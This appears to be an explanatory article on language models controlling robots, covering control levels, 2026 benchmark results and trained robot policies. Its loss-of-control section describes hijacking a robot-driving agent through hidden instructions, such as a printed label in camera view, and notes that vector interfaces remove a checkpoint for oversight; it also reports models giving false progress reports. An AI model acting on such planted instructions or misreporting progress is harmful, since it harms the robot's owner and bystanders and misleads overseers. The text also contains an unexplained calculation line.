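# Language models connected to sensors and machines: what they can do, and what this means for loss of control

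## How a language model is connected to a machine

A language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text, and now usually images too, and produces text in response to its input. That text can be an answer to a question, computer code or a command to another program, which is why a language model can run a machine. Software already controls robot arms, drones and laboratory instruments, and it can pass along commands that a language model has written. Google researchers had a language model directing a kitchen robot in 2022. By the autumn of 2026, several groups had let general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra command robot arms themselves, with no extra training, and had measured how well they did.

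People care about connecting language models to sensors and machines partly for practical reasons, such as automating factories and laboratories. They also care because some AI researchers worry that people could lose control of AI systems. Much of that discussion concerns systems that act only through a computer. A system that can also see a room through cameras and move objects in it might depend less on people, or it might still be too clumsy for that to matter.

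### The parts

Sensors turn physical quantities into numbers. For example, a camera records light, and an encoder in a joint measures the joint's angle. Actuators, mostly electric motors, turn numbers into motion. A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a machine can move, so an elbow that only bends has one. The working end of an arm is its end effector, usually a gripper with two fingers. A gripper's pose is described by six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, and an arm generally needs at least six joints to put the gripper in any pose within reach. The kitchen robot of 2022 had an arm with seven joints, so its elbow could move while the gripper stayed still.

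Control frequency is the number of new commands a machine receives per second, measured in hertz (Hz). The frequency needed depends on the task. A legged robot that has started to tip over needs its next command much sooner than a robot arm reaching for a cube that is sitting still on a table. Language models produce commands slowly. The model in *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), which had 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), produced one to three commands a second. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) allowed general-purpose models 40 commands per trial, and the trials took several minutes, so each command took at least several seconds on average. Designers therefore use a faster and much simpler program to fill in the motion between commands. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where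 language models controlled a simulated robot, that program ran each movement at 25 Hz.

In robotics, a policy is a rule that turns observations into actions. A trained robot policy is a neural network that has learned such a rule from robot data, often recordings of people steering the robot through a task.

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) divides each pass of the loop into five steps. The system collects an observation, retrieves anything relevant from memory, proposes an action, checks the proposal, and executes it, which changes the surroundings and the memory for the next pass. Only the proposal has to come from the language model, and the harness can handle the other steps. The harness is the software around the model that supplies images, tools and memory and limits what the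 model may command. Here, a tool is a named command with blanks for the model to fill in.

### One full cycle

Suppose someone types "put the cube in the bowl" to a robot like the one Leet and colleagues used, but with one arm instead of two. The harness sends the language model this instruction, a description of how to operate the robot, pictures from an overhead camera and a wrist camera, and the current readings from the arm and gripper. The model has to estimate where the cube is from the pictures, because none of the other inputs give its position.

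The model replies with a call to a tool named move_to, which has seven blanks: three coordinates measured from the base of the arm, three angles for the gripper's orientation, and a gripper opening between 0 (shut) and 1 (fully open). With invented numbers, and with the angles chosen so that the gripper always points straight down, the whole job might go like this:

| Call | Forward, left, up (metres) | Gripper | Purpose |
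| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.35, −0.10, 0.20 | 0.8 | Hover over the cube |
| 2 | 0.35, −0.10, 0.02 | 0.8 | Lower the open fingers around it |
| 3 | 0.35, −0.10, 0.02 | 0 | Close |
| 4 | 0.35, −0.10, 0.20 | 0 | Lift |
| 5 | 0.30, 0.15, 0.20 | 0 | Carry the cube over the bowl |
| 6 | 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 | 0 | Lower it |
| 7 | 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.8 | Let go |

Motors cannot use a position in space; they need joint angles. Inverse kinematics is the calculation that gets from one to the other, and for a simplified arm it is school geometry. Take an upper arm and a forearm of 30 cm each, moving in one vertical plane, and a target 40 cm straight in front of the shoulder. Shoulder, elbow and target form a triangle with sides of 30, 30 and 40, and the law of cosines gives the angle γ at the elbow:

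cos γ = (30² + 30² − 40²) / (2 × 30 × 30) ≈ 0.11, so γ ≈ 84°

The other two angles are 48° each. The upper arm can point 48° above the line to the target, and the forearm then reaches down to the target. The upper arm can also point 48° below the line, so the software needs a rule for choosing between the two. A target 70 cm away has no solution. An arm with six or seven joints takes more algebra, but some targets still have several solutions and others have none.

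Inverse kinematics does not check whether a target is sensible. Leet and colleagues put two guards between the calculation and the motors. One clips each value to the arm's operating limits, so a request to open the gripper wider than the hardware allows opens it as wide as possible. The other caps the distance an arm can travel in one action, to prevent sudden large movements that could damage equipment or injure someone nearby. As they describe them, neither guard checks what is on the table, so a short movement within both limits can still knock over a glass.

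Then the arm moves, the harness adds the new pictures and readings to the model's input, and the model makes its next call. The model needs this new input because arms sag under their own weight and calibration drifts, so a physical arm rarely ends up exactly where it was sent. The input also helps show whether an action worked. If the gripper should have closed to 0 after call 3 but stopped at 0.4, it probably has the cube between its fingers. This check fails for thin objects. When models picked up bowls by the rim, Leet and colleagues found readings of 0.02 to 0.05, the same as when the gripper closed on nothing, and the only reliable test was to try lifting the bowl.

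The model has two other tools, `done` and `give_up`, and calling either one ends the loop. It must give a reason when it calls `give_up`. The loop also ends after 40 actions or if the hardware fails. A call to `done` records only the model's conclusion that it has finished, so someone else has to check whether the cube is in the bowl.

Harnesses differ in ways that change what the model has to do. Zhang and colleagues' harness rejects an invalid target instead of clipping it, and returns an error. The arm stays where it was, and the model tries again from the same pictures. After the arm moves, the harness reports how far the gripper ended up from its target. It keeps the full text of the exchange but only the two most recent sets of pictures. It has no ready-made "pick" or "place" command, because such a command would solve part of the task outside the model. Zhang and colleagues add that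 this conversion does not guarantee a path free of collisions.

### From choosing skills to giving commands, 2022 to 2026

The early systems left much less to the language model. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, began with the problem that a model knows nothing of the kitchen it is advising on. Asked for help with a spilled drink, it may well propose a vacuum cleaner, which is no use if there isn't one or if the robot cannot work it. Their method, SayCan, therefore restricted the model to rating a fixed stock of trained skills, each with a short label such as "find a sponge". For an instruction *i* and a situation *s*, the system picked the skill whose label ℓ had the highest value of

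p(ℓ | *i*) × p(success | *s*, ℓ)

The first factor came from the language model and measured how likely the label was as the next step. The second came from a separate network trained to estimate, from the robot's current observation, whether the skill would succeed. The robot carried out the highest-scoring skill, the system added that skill's label to the text, and the process repeated until the highest-scoring option was "done".

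Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In the mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, the plan was correct 84% of the time and the robot completed the task 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen those figures were 81% and 60%, so the move reduced task completion much more than plan accuracy. Without the estimates of whether each skill would succeed, correct plans in the mock kitchen dropped to 67%. The gap between planning and execution was widest for requests involving drawers, where the plan was correct for all 21 requests but the robot completed only a third of them. SayCan also had no proper way to detect that a skill had just failed, because it received information about its surroundings only through the success estimates for the next step.

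Another drawback of a fixed set of skills is that the robot can't follow "move the can a bit to the right" unless the set includes a skill for moving things a bit to the right. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had the model write a short program instead. Such a program can call a function that finds the can, close the gripper on it, read the gripper's position, move it ten centimetres to the right and let go. It can also contain loops and conditions ("move right until you see the apple"). *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) treats this as the point where systems stopped selecting from predefined skills and began to produce the policy itself as code. The harness in *Code as Policies* checked each program for import statements and a few other risky constructions before running it, an early form of the guards described above.

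Liang and colleagues measured success rates only in simulation, on a table of coloured blocks and bowls. On multi-step instructions of a kind not included in the examples, programs written by a language model succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 64% for a language model planning in ordinary sentences and zero for a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations. On familiar instructions that required precise placement, the trained policy succeeded 97% of the time and the programs 89%. The programs could use only the perception and movement functions that someone had already supplied, and no one could tell in advance whether a given program was correct.

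In both of these systems the language model worked from text, and other software processed the images. In *PaLM-E*, Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) trained encoders that turn an image, or a list of object positions, into the same kind of vector that the model uses for words, and put these vectors in the sentence where words would go. The model still produced a list of steps in plain text, which separate low-level policies carried out, but it could now take in a new image after each step and revise the plan. A few months later, RT-2 produced the robot's movements directly. Brohan and colleagues wrote each movement as a short string of whole numbers and trained the model to produce these strings as well as ordinary answers to questions about web images. They called the result a vision-language-action model (VLA), and it became a common design for trained robot policies. The web data improved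 RT-2's understanding of instructions and objects, but its physical skills stayed within the range of the robot data, which had taken 13 robots 17 months to collect.

In the approach that came in 2026, the language model still commands the robot directly but has no robot training. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers had already got GPT-4 to write out gripper paths by 2024, though they used separate models to locate the objects. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, using the loop described above, outscored all 40 trained robot policies on a public simulated benchmark, although it completed fewer than a quarter of its trials.

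### Loss of control, accidents and misuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines loss-of-control scenarios as those in which one or more AI systems come to "operate outside of anyone's control, with regaining control being either extremely costly or impossible". For this to happen, the systems would need capabilities that could undermine human control and a tendency to use them that way, and people would have to deploy the systems where they have, or can gain, the access to do harm. Connecting a model to a machine most obviously affects the last condition. The definition covers active loss of control, where the systems themselves undermine oversight. The report separately discusses passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control.

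Experts disagree widely on how likely loss of control is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. By July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from a meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes, called behaviour that undermines control an early warning and a major practical challenge for safety testing.

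Most robot failures are not loss of control. When Zhang and colleagues moved from simulation to real robot arms, GPT-6 Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements that damaged the equipment. This was an accident, because the model was attempting its assigned task but did it badly, and the researchers stopped the tests. The International AI Safety Report 2026 places loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The two differ, though, in whether people can still step in and stop the system.

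Misuse doesn't require a malfunction. Leet and colleagues give the example of a malicious user who gets a model-driven arm to help produce dangerous chemical or biological agents. The machine does what its operator wants, so giving the operator better control makes matters worse. Hijacking is harder to classify. An attacker can turn an agent against its user by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, and a printed label in view of a robot's camera could presumably do the same. The robot's owner has then lost control of it, but the attacker has gained some, so by the definition above this counts as misuse for as long as the attacker can steer the robot.

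## How much of the robot the model controls itself

A language model that sends a gripper position leaves the joint angles and motor forces to other software. Engineers can give the model more of the work, by having it set the force at every joint. They can also give it less, by having it write "grasp the blue cube and lift it" for a trained robot policy to carry out. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) classifies systems by what the model outputs and what turns that output into movement. Sorted in a similar way, the main options are:

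| Level | What the model sends | How often | What other software does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint torques | A turning force for each joint | Every control step, dozens of times a second for a legged robot | Passes the numbers to the motors |
| Motion targets | A gripper pose or a set of joint angles | Every few seconds | Works out the joint angles and drives the motors |
| Controller program | Code that turns sensor readings into motor commands | Once, and again after each revision | Runs the code at every control step |
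| Reinforcement learning | A reward function, a network design and a training schedule | Once per training run | Trains a network, which then controls the robot |
| Steering a trained policy | A walking speed, a short instruction or a correction | From once per movement to once per subtask | Produces the movements |

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) ran the same models at all of these levels. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the results on 9 July 2026.

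### The Embody tests

The benchmark suite, Embody, covered twelve models. Six were Anthropic's own, from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Two each came from OpenAI and Google, and one each from Moonshot and Alibaba. Every model received the same prompts at each level.

Most of the robots were simulated. The simple systems were a pendulum to balance, a one-legged hopper and a pinball game called TwinFlipper, which Berman and colleagues invented so that it could not have been in any model's training data. The harder ones were the Unitree Go2, a robot dog with 12 joints, the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29, and a Franka Panda arm with seven. The researchers also took a physical Go2 around an office.

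Each model usually got 35 trials in each setting. On the arm it got 200, with five starting arrangements for each of 40 kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Each model also got 100 trials per condition in which it steered the robot dog through navigation tasks.

The composite score is an average over robots and tasks, excluding navigation tasks. It ranged from 0.115 for Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. Because it combines very different measures, such as balancing time and completed kitchen tasks, a score of 0.389 does not mean that Mythos Preview completed 39% of the tasks. The score also does not show the effect of the level of control, which was often as large as the difference between models.

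### Setting the joint torques

At the lowest level, the model reads the state of the robot and replies with one number per joint. Berman and colleagues report that the legged robots need a command roughly every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

83 / 0.4 ≈ 208 and 83 / 0.2 = 415

The models were therefore 200 to 400 times too slow. To see what that means for balance, treat the robot as a stiff pole with its weight at height *h* above the floor. If the pole starts at rest with a small lean θ₀ and nothing corrects it, the lean after *t* seconds is about

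θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t √(g/h))

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With the weight 70 cm up, a lean of one degree grows to 45 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. The robot would be on its way to the floor before the first correction arrived.

Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while a model worked out its next command, because two seconds of balancing needs about 166 commands, which the models take 7 to 14 minutes to produce. Images and reasoning add to the delay. A turn with one or two images usually took 5 to 15 seconds, and Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds at a high reasoning setting.

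Pausing gave the models as much time as they needed, but most still did badly. Opus 4.6 could keep the simulated Go2 balanced by setting its torques but could not get it to stand up. No model ever got the G1 up from the floor, whether by setting the torques, writing a program or training a network. For a single model, 35 failures in a row would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8% (at 95% confidence), but every model failed every time. The Claude models did improve somewhat between Opus 4 and Opus 4.7 on the easier task of keeping the G1 upright from a standing start.

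So a faster model would not be enough. Networks trained for one robot are already fast enough. The controller described in Hugging Face's *Motius HumanoidGPT G1* reads the G1's state 50 times a second and returns a command for all 29 joints each time.

### Sending motion targets to an arm

For the LIBERO tasks, Berman and colleagues left the simulator running while the model computed its next command, because an arm bolted to a table doesn't fall over between commands. The model sent seven numbers describing how the gripper should move, then received new images and force readings. As in the cube example, it had to find the objects in the images itself.

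The models' full success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, with Mythos Preview the highest at 11 of 200 trials. To put a plate on the stove, for example, a model must choose the right object, approach it well, grasp it firmly and release it accurately, and one mistake can ruin the attempt. Opus 4.6 reached, touched and grasped the target object much more often than Opus 4 and 4.1, but it rarely finished the task. Mythos Preview completed more tasks than Opus 4.6 while touching and grasping objects less often, because Opus 4.6 made more mistakes and then had to correct them.

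*EmbodiedBench* (Yang et al., 2025) had already tested 24 models on a different set of tasks and found the same weakness. The models did well at high-level tasks but poorly at low-level manipulation, where the best one, GPT-4o, averaged 28.9%.

Most later work on "direct control" is also at this level and doesn't involve torques. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) defines direct robot control as a model generating numerical targets such as gripper poses, joint angles and gripper openings. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a simulated two-armed robot held the targets from each request for one to ten steps at 25 Hz, or 0.04 to 0.4 seconds of robot time.

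Models can also choose the joint movements directly instead of choosing a gripper pose. *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports 20% success with this approach without any demonstrations, and 40% when the model wrote eight frames of movement at a time. The models planned movements of similar size regardless of how long the robot had to carry them out, which suggests they are poor at judging how fast a movement should be.

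### Writing the controller

A model can avoid the speed problem by writing a program. It can spend minutes on a short Python function, which an ordinary computer then runs at every control step.

With this method, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview balanced the simulated Go2 for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues considered long enough to show stable balance. Google's Gemini 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote similarly good controllers, although both were far behind when they set the motor torques directly. A test of torque control alone would have made these two models look much worse than the other three at balancing a robot dog.

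Much of the newer Claude models' lead on the simple robots came from revision. Their first attempts at the pendulum and the pinball game were mostly no better than those of older models, but the newer models improved much more after seeing what had gone wrong. Only a few models ever balanced the robot dog robustly on the first try. The researchers reset the simulation between tries, but a physical robot that falls over might not be fit for another attempt.

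By November 2026, newer models could write programs that made a simulated humanoid walk. In *ControlHarbor*, Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5 one hour per session to write a control program that used no neural networks. The simulated legged robots needed a new command every 8 to 15 milliseconds. To pass the hardest basic test, a program had to move the robot a minimum distance and achieve at least 90% of a reinforcement-learning network's "return", the score the network was trained to maximise. Programs passed in three of nine sessions on the humanoid, three of nine on a two-legged walker and one of nine on a hopper.

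These controllers were fragile. All three humanoid programs that had passed fell when Wei and colleagues weakened the motors by 20%. When the task required both speed and robustness, two of nine sessions produced a program that withstood weaker motors, extra weight, lower friction, stronger gravity and a moderate push. The programs from all nine sessions tested with a stronger push of 100 newtons failed, while one trained network passed that test.

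A common reason for failure was that the models tested their work on too few cases. Each could try its controller on five known starting conditions, and the graders then used 40 others. In 42 of the 115 failed sessions, the program had done well on the five and then failed on the 40. If a controller passes all *n* trials, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

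1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which gives 45% for five trials and 7% for 40.

The models also relied on known methods. Every controller they submitted for the legged robots belonged to a standard family, most often SIMBICON, a walking design that animation researchers published in 2007. This hardly matters to someone who wants a robot to walk, but it makes the result weaker evidence that a model could work out how to control a machine that textbooks don't cover. The closest test of that ability was an unusual soft arm driven by air pressure. The models passed it in all 27 sessions, again with a method from the research literature.

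### Training a controller

In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions and is adjusted to increase the numerical reward it receives. This network, not the language model, chooses the robot's movements. In the Embody tests, the language model wrote the reward function, set the training schedule and designed the network, which a standard algorithm called PPO then trained. The time limit was 1.5 hours for the simple robots and four hours for the legged ones, and the network could have at most 200,000 parameters.

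Nearly all the models did worse on the simple robots when they trained a policy than when they wrote a controller themselves. Training required them to make several choices that depend on one another, and each mistake used up a training run. The difference was clearest in the pinball game, where only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent player. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview also trained the best policies for the legged robots, though neither produced one that could get the G1 off the floor.

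Human engineers can train a controller that gets a humanoid up from the floor, as the robot maker 1X reports doing in *redwood mobility*. 1X also says that off-the-shelf software and a desktop graphics processor can train a two-legged robot in simulation to stand and follow walking commands in under an hour. Getting up is harder and isn't included in that hour, so the models' four hours may have been barely enough. But the models probably failed the G1 task more because of how they set up the training than because of any limit of the method.

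### Steering a trained policy

Many commercial robot dogs come with a trained walking policy that takes joystick-like commands. The language model sends a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning speed. The policy moves the legs and keeps the robot balanced, so the model only has to choose where the robot goes.

Berman and colleagues tested this with eleven navigation tasks in simulation and gave each model a combined score from 0 to 100. Mythos Preview reached 54 at its highest reasoning setting, and Opus 4.6 scored between 38 and 40. The models could usually manage simple trips but failed when they had to keep track of their position for a long time, remember a layout or plan a whole route in advance. Newer models were not better at everything. Opus 4.7 was much better than Opus 4.6 at noticing that a turn had fallen short, but it scored 3% on a task with invisible walls across the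 direct path, where Opus 4.6 had scored 15%.

In one task, the model had no camera and had to use a map of an L-shaped hallway to write every command before the robot moved. A few practice runs helped all the models, and Mythos Preview needed only one. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded even after 20 practice runs. They seem to have learned one sequence of commands rather than how to plan such a route.

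For arms, the trained policy is usually a VLA. The harness in *Atomic Policy* (2026) breaks a job into short instructions such as "grasp the blue cube and lift it" and sends them one at a time to a VLA called π0.5, which finds the cube in its camera images and produces the motion. The language model cannot fix every failure by rewording the instruction. According to *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026), a VLA may ignore the words altogether, or may never have learned the skill, as when a robot trained to pick things up and put them down is asked to pour from a cup. Words are also imprecise about distances. *MolmoAct* (2025) describes a VLA that can instead follow a line drawn on the camera image, which marks the gripper's path with up to five points.

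### Supervising a VLA

Berman and colleagues used MolmoAct differently. At each step it proposed a movement, which the language model could accept, edit or replace. All the language models completed far more of the 40 kitchen tasks with this help than without it.

The language models also did worse when supervising MolmoAct than MolmoAct did alone. MolmoAct's developers had reported an average success rate of 86.6% on LIBERO, so corrections could lower the success rate much more than they could raise it. The language models corrected movements that would have worked. Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, did worse here than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it overrode MolmoAct too often. Berman and colleagues write in their summary that the best supervisors close most of the gap with MolmoAct alone, but later write that every model still performed substantially worse.

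A supervisor should be more useful when the VLA is wrong. To test this, the researchers wrote three new tasks, set in familiar LIBERO scenes, that MolmoAct could not complete in any of their baseline trials. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 accepted its proposals about as often as on the familiar tasks. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 accepted far fewer, which suggests that they could detect when MolmoAct was failing. Several models had some successes, but only Mythos Preview completed a significant portion of the new tasks. This is modest evidence that a language model can extend what a VLA can do, because a single success was enough to beat MolmoAct's score of zero and each model had only 36 trials.

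GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, was available by September. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), it completed 24 of 50 two-armed tasks with π0.5 and 13 of the same 50 when it controlled the arms alone. When the two worked together, π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the movement steps. The combination was much better at folding clothes and building a tower, but GPT-6 Astra alone was better at sorting objects into categories. That makes sense if π0.5 is better at moving and GPT-6 Astra is better at deciding what belongs where.

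### Why a cursor helped and a depth map did not

When a model misses a plate, it may have misjudged where the plate is, or it may have seen the plate correctly and moved badly. Berman and colleagues gave the models extra visual information to try to find out which was the cause.

The most useful addition for the arm was a cursor, a small red X on the image from the gripper's camera. The model could move the cursor and look up which object was under it and how far away that object was. On a subset of ten tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% (3 of 50 trials) to 32% (16 of 50) with the cursor. Both rates are rough because there were so few trials, but their 95% intervals (about 2–16% and 21–46%) don't overlap, and every other model also improved a lot.

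Neither a depth map, which colours each point by its distance, nor an overlay that outlined and labelled the objects made much difference. A depth map contains the same distance that the cursor reports, but the model has to find the right spot and convert its colour into a distance. The cursor gives the model a number for the point it chose, which the model can use directly in its next command. Berman and colleagues similarly describe the signal in the overlays as too diffuse.

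The compass did the same for navigation. It added the robot's heading in degrees as text beside each camera image, and it raised the scores in every configuration tested. Without it, a model has to work out the robot's heading from its past commands and what it can see. If the robot turns 80 degrees each time the model asks for 90, and the model doesn't notice, its estimate will be off by 40 degrees after four turns, an error that a compass reading removes.

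The other navigation aids mostly made little difference or slightly lowered scores. The exception was a camera that followed the robot from behind and above, which raised Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points and Opus 4.7's by 5.8 but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6.

The older models had more trouble recognizing what was in the images. When the researchers replaced the images with descriptions written by Gemini 3.1, the older Claude models improved, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 got slightly worse. The newer models evidently got information from the images that the descriptions left out. More reasoning time made little difference in most tests. Mythos Preview gained nearly 14 points in navigation between its worst and best reasoning settings, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 changed by four points or less.

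### A robot dog in the office

The physical Go2 had the same trouble with position, and a few problems the simulation had not included. In one test, the robot started about 25 feet (7.6 metres) from an overturned table marked with a large blue X. It faced away from the table and had to walk to within a metre of it. The models turned the robot until the table came into view and then set off. Many stopped too early. Older models drifted off course and sometimes reported that they were getting closer while the robot was walking away from the table. Grok 4.1 Fast, an xAI model that was not among the twelve, sent the robot towards a glass door because it had seen the table's reflection in the glass. The researchers stopped the robot before it hit the door.

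The visual aids could also mislead the model. In another run, Opus 4.6 used a green crosshair in the middle of the camera image to notice that the robot was veering off course in a hallway. Later it saw a small rubbish bin to the left of the crosshair and concluded that the way was clear. The bin was directly in front of the robot, which got a leg caught in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

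No model completed a full loop of the office corridors with any harness that Berman and colleagues tried. Models missed the opening to the next corridor, or turned too far and went back the way they had come. The team ran too few of these trials to give success rates, but the trials are still useful as a check because the failures resemble those in the simulator.

### What access changes

Berman and colleagues conclude that developers should treat a model's access level as a core part of the system when they test or deploy it, because "small changes in tools or control can produce large changes in capability". Their results support this. The cursor made Mythos Preview about five times as successful without any change to the model. With a trained walking policy, models went from failing to make a robot dog stand to steering one through simple mazes. A safety test that gives a model only torque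 control would be a poor measure of what it could do with the software that ships with a commercial robot.

The same results show that a model steering a trained policy mostly gets the skills the policy already has. SayCan had a similar limit because its stock of skills was fixed. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) notes that earlier work found a trade-off between the convenience of high-level commands and the greater range of low-level ones. A model's physical abilities in a loss-of-control scenario therefore depend a lot on which policies and machines people connect to it, and people can restrict those abilities by withholding some policies or machines.

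That restriction may become harder to maintain. Isola (2026) argues in *Robot-Use Agents* that a language model running in the cloud could use any internet-connected robot as a tool, needing only a software update that gives the model access to the robot's sensors and motors. He expects users to grant permission but warns that the connection could be vulnerable to hackers. He also thinks slow responses and poor reliability still limit such systems. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals its view of how AI agents should interact*, Anthropic has since previewed a standard that lets a model coordinate several instruments through one interface. The company acknowledges that agents using it still need expert supervision.

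The July scores for arms are out of date. On a different simulated benchmark, Zhang and colleagues measured success rates of 0.88% for GPT-5.5 and 22.48% for GPT-6 Astra in September, and in November Anthropic reported 64.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 from its own internal runs, as Wei and colleagues note. The humanoid results have also changed since July. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), published on 25 November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with a simulated G1, although none of the ten tasks was to get up from the floor.

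## Control policies trained on robot data

A language model that steers a trained policy can mostly use only the skills the policy already has. How much it could do in an unfamiliar building therefore depends on how developers train these policies and how well the training carries over to new places. Most recent policies for robot arms and humanoids are VLAs, like RT-2.

### How a VLA turns a picture into a movement

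Developers usually build a VLA from a model that already connects images with text. An image encoder cuts each camera image into small squares and turns each square into a vector, a long list of numbers. The words of the instruction become vectors too. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, combines these vectors, often together with readings from the robot's joints. The last part of the network produces the movement.

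The training data are recordings of a person steering the robot through a task, with the pictures and commands stored at each moment. During training, the network receives the task instruction and the pictures from one moment, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to bring its output closer to the command the person gave at that moment.

This procedure measures how closely the policy matches the demonstrator, not whether the robot finished the task. It also covers only the situations that demonstrators encountered. If the policy moves the gripper two centimetres too far, the cameras may show a view that isn't in the recordings. The next command is then likely to be worse, and the errors can build up.

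RT-2 and OpenVLA, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an open model with seven billion parameters, write movements as tokens, the units in which language models write text. The software divides the range of each number in a command into 256 intervals and gives each interval its own token. If one command can move the gripper up to 5 cm either way, an interval is about 0.4 mm wide, so rounding does little harm. Speed is a bigger problem, because the network produces its tokens one after another. A two-armed robot with seven numbers per arm and 50 commands a second would need

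2 × 7 × 50 = 700 tokens per second

which is far more than RT-2 produced at one to three commands a second.

### Flow matching

The robotics company Physical Intelligence avoided this problem in π0, a VLA from 2024. It added a smaller network, called an action expert, that generates all the numbers together by flow matching. In training, the software takes a recorded movement, mixes it with random noise, and has the network predict the direction from the noise to the movement. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

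L(θ) = E ‖ v(X, τ, o; θ) − (A − ε) ‖², with X = τA + (1 − τ)ε

- A is the recorded movement, a list of all the numbers in a short sequence of commands.
- ε is a list of the same length filled with random noise.
- τ is a random number between 0 (all noise) and 1 (all movement).
- X is the resulting mixture of movement and noise.
- o is the observation, meaning the pictures, the instruction and the joint readings.
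- θ stands for the network's parameters, and v is its output.
- ‖ ‖² adds up the squared errors, and E averages over the demonstrations, the noise and τ.

For example, if one number in the movement is 0.30, its noise is −0.50 and τ = 0.25, then the mixture is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × (−0.50) = −0.30. The correct direction is 0.30 − (−0.50) = 0.80. If the network predicts 0.70, the squared error is 0.01.

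When the robot is operating, there is no recorded movement to start from, so the software starts from noise, a set of random numbers. The network predicts a direction in which to change the numbers, and the software moves them a tenth of the way along it. After ten such steps, the numbers describe a movement. π0 therefore needs ten passes through the action expert to produce a second of two-armed motion, instead of generating 700 tokens.

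A simpler method would train the network to output the movement directly and penalise the squared error, but this can fail when demonstrators disagree. Suppose half of them reached around a glass on the left and half on the right. The output with the smallest average error is the path halfway between, which goes straight into the glass. Flow matching avoids this because the network receives the partly formed movement as input at every step. Once that movement leans slightly to the left, a leftward path becomes more likely, and the remaining steps push it further left. Tokens also avoid the problem, because the software can pick one of two likely tokens without averaging them.

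### Several actions at once

Most of these policies output a short sequence of commands, called an action chunk. π0 produces 50 commands at a time. On its 50 Hz robots, that is enough for one second, and it computes a new chunk every half second. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, a VLA introduced in March 2025, takes about 250 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a chunk. Chunks let it send its robots 50 commands a second, when it could send only about four if it produced them one at a time.

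Chunks also reduce the build-up of errors, since the policy makes fewer separate decisions, and they keep the movement consistent. A policy that decided afresh at every step might start to pass the glass on the left and then switch to the right. But the robot carries out the rest of a chunk based on old pictures. If someone moves the glass just after the policy has computed half a second of motion, the robot may reach for where the glass used to be.

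### Slow and fast networks

Another way to get speed is to divide the work between two networks. *Helix*, from the American robot maker Figure, describes a design for humanoids in which a slow vision-language model, called System 2, interprets the scene and the instruction. It passes its result to a fast policy, System 1, which produces commands 200 times a second. *Helix* reports that Figure trained both networks together on about 500 hours of teleoperated robot data, using an ordinary regression loss, the simpler method described above. Flow matching is therefore not essential.

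System 2 sends System 1 a vector instead of a sentence. The vector can contain details that "grasp the blue cube" leaves out, such as the cube's exact position. But people can read a sentence, and a harness can log it or block it. Nobody can tell what the robot is about to do by looking at a vector. Designs like this therefore remove a convenient place to check what a robot will do, although guards on the final motor commands still work.

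The next version added a third network for balance. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that this controller, System 0, was trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and with reinforcement learning in simulation, and that it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

### Policies that predict video

A world-action model (WAM) also predicts what the cameras will see next. Zhang and colleagues give two examples. DreamZero generates video and actions together. Cosmos Policy starts from a video model and represents future images, actions and values (estimates of how well things will turn out) in the same internal form.

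WAMs are attractive because they can learn from ordinary video of people, which shows what happens when a hand pushes a cup but doesn't record motor commands. They need robot data mainly to connect what they have learned to the robot's own motors. However, predicting images takes extra computation and so far has not given WAMs a clear lead. On RoboDojo, the simulated benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, OpenWAM-α ranked fourth among the 40 trained policies, with an average success rate of 11.92%. The best, DM0.5, reached 19.34%.

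### The shortage of robot data

Language models learn from text that people had already put on the internet, but hardly anyone had recorded robot movements before robotics companies needed them. Recording them takes robots and operators. The usual method is teleoperation, in which the operator moves a second copy of the robot's arm or uses hand controllers while the robot follows. An hour of demonstrations takes at least an hour of a person's work.

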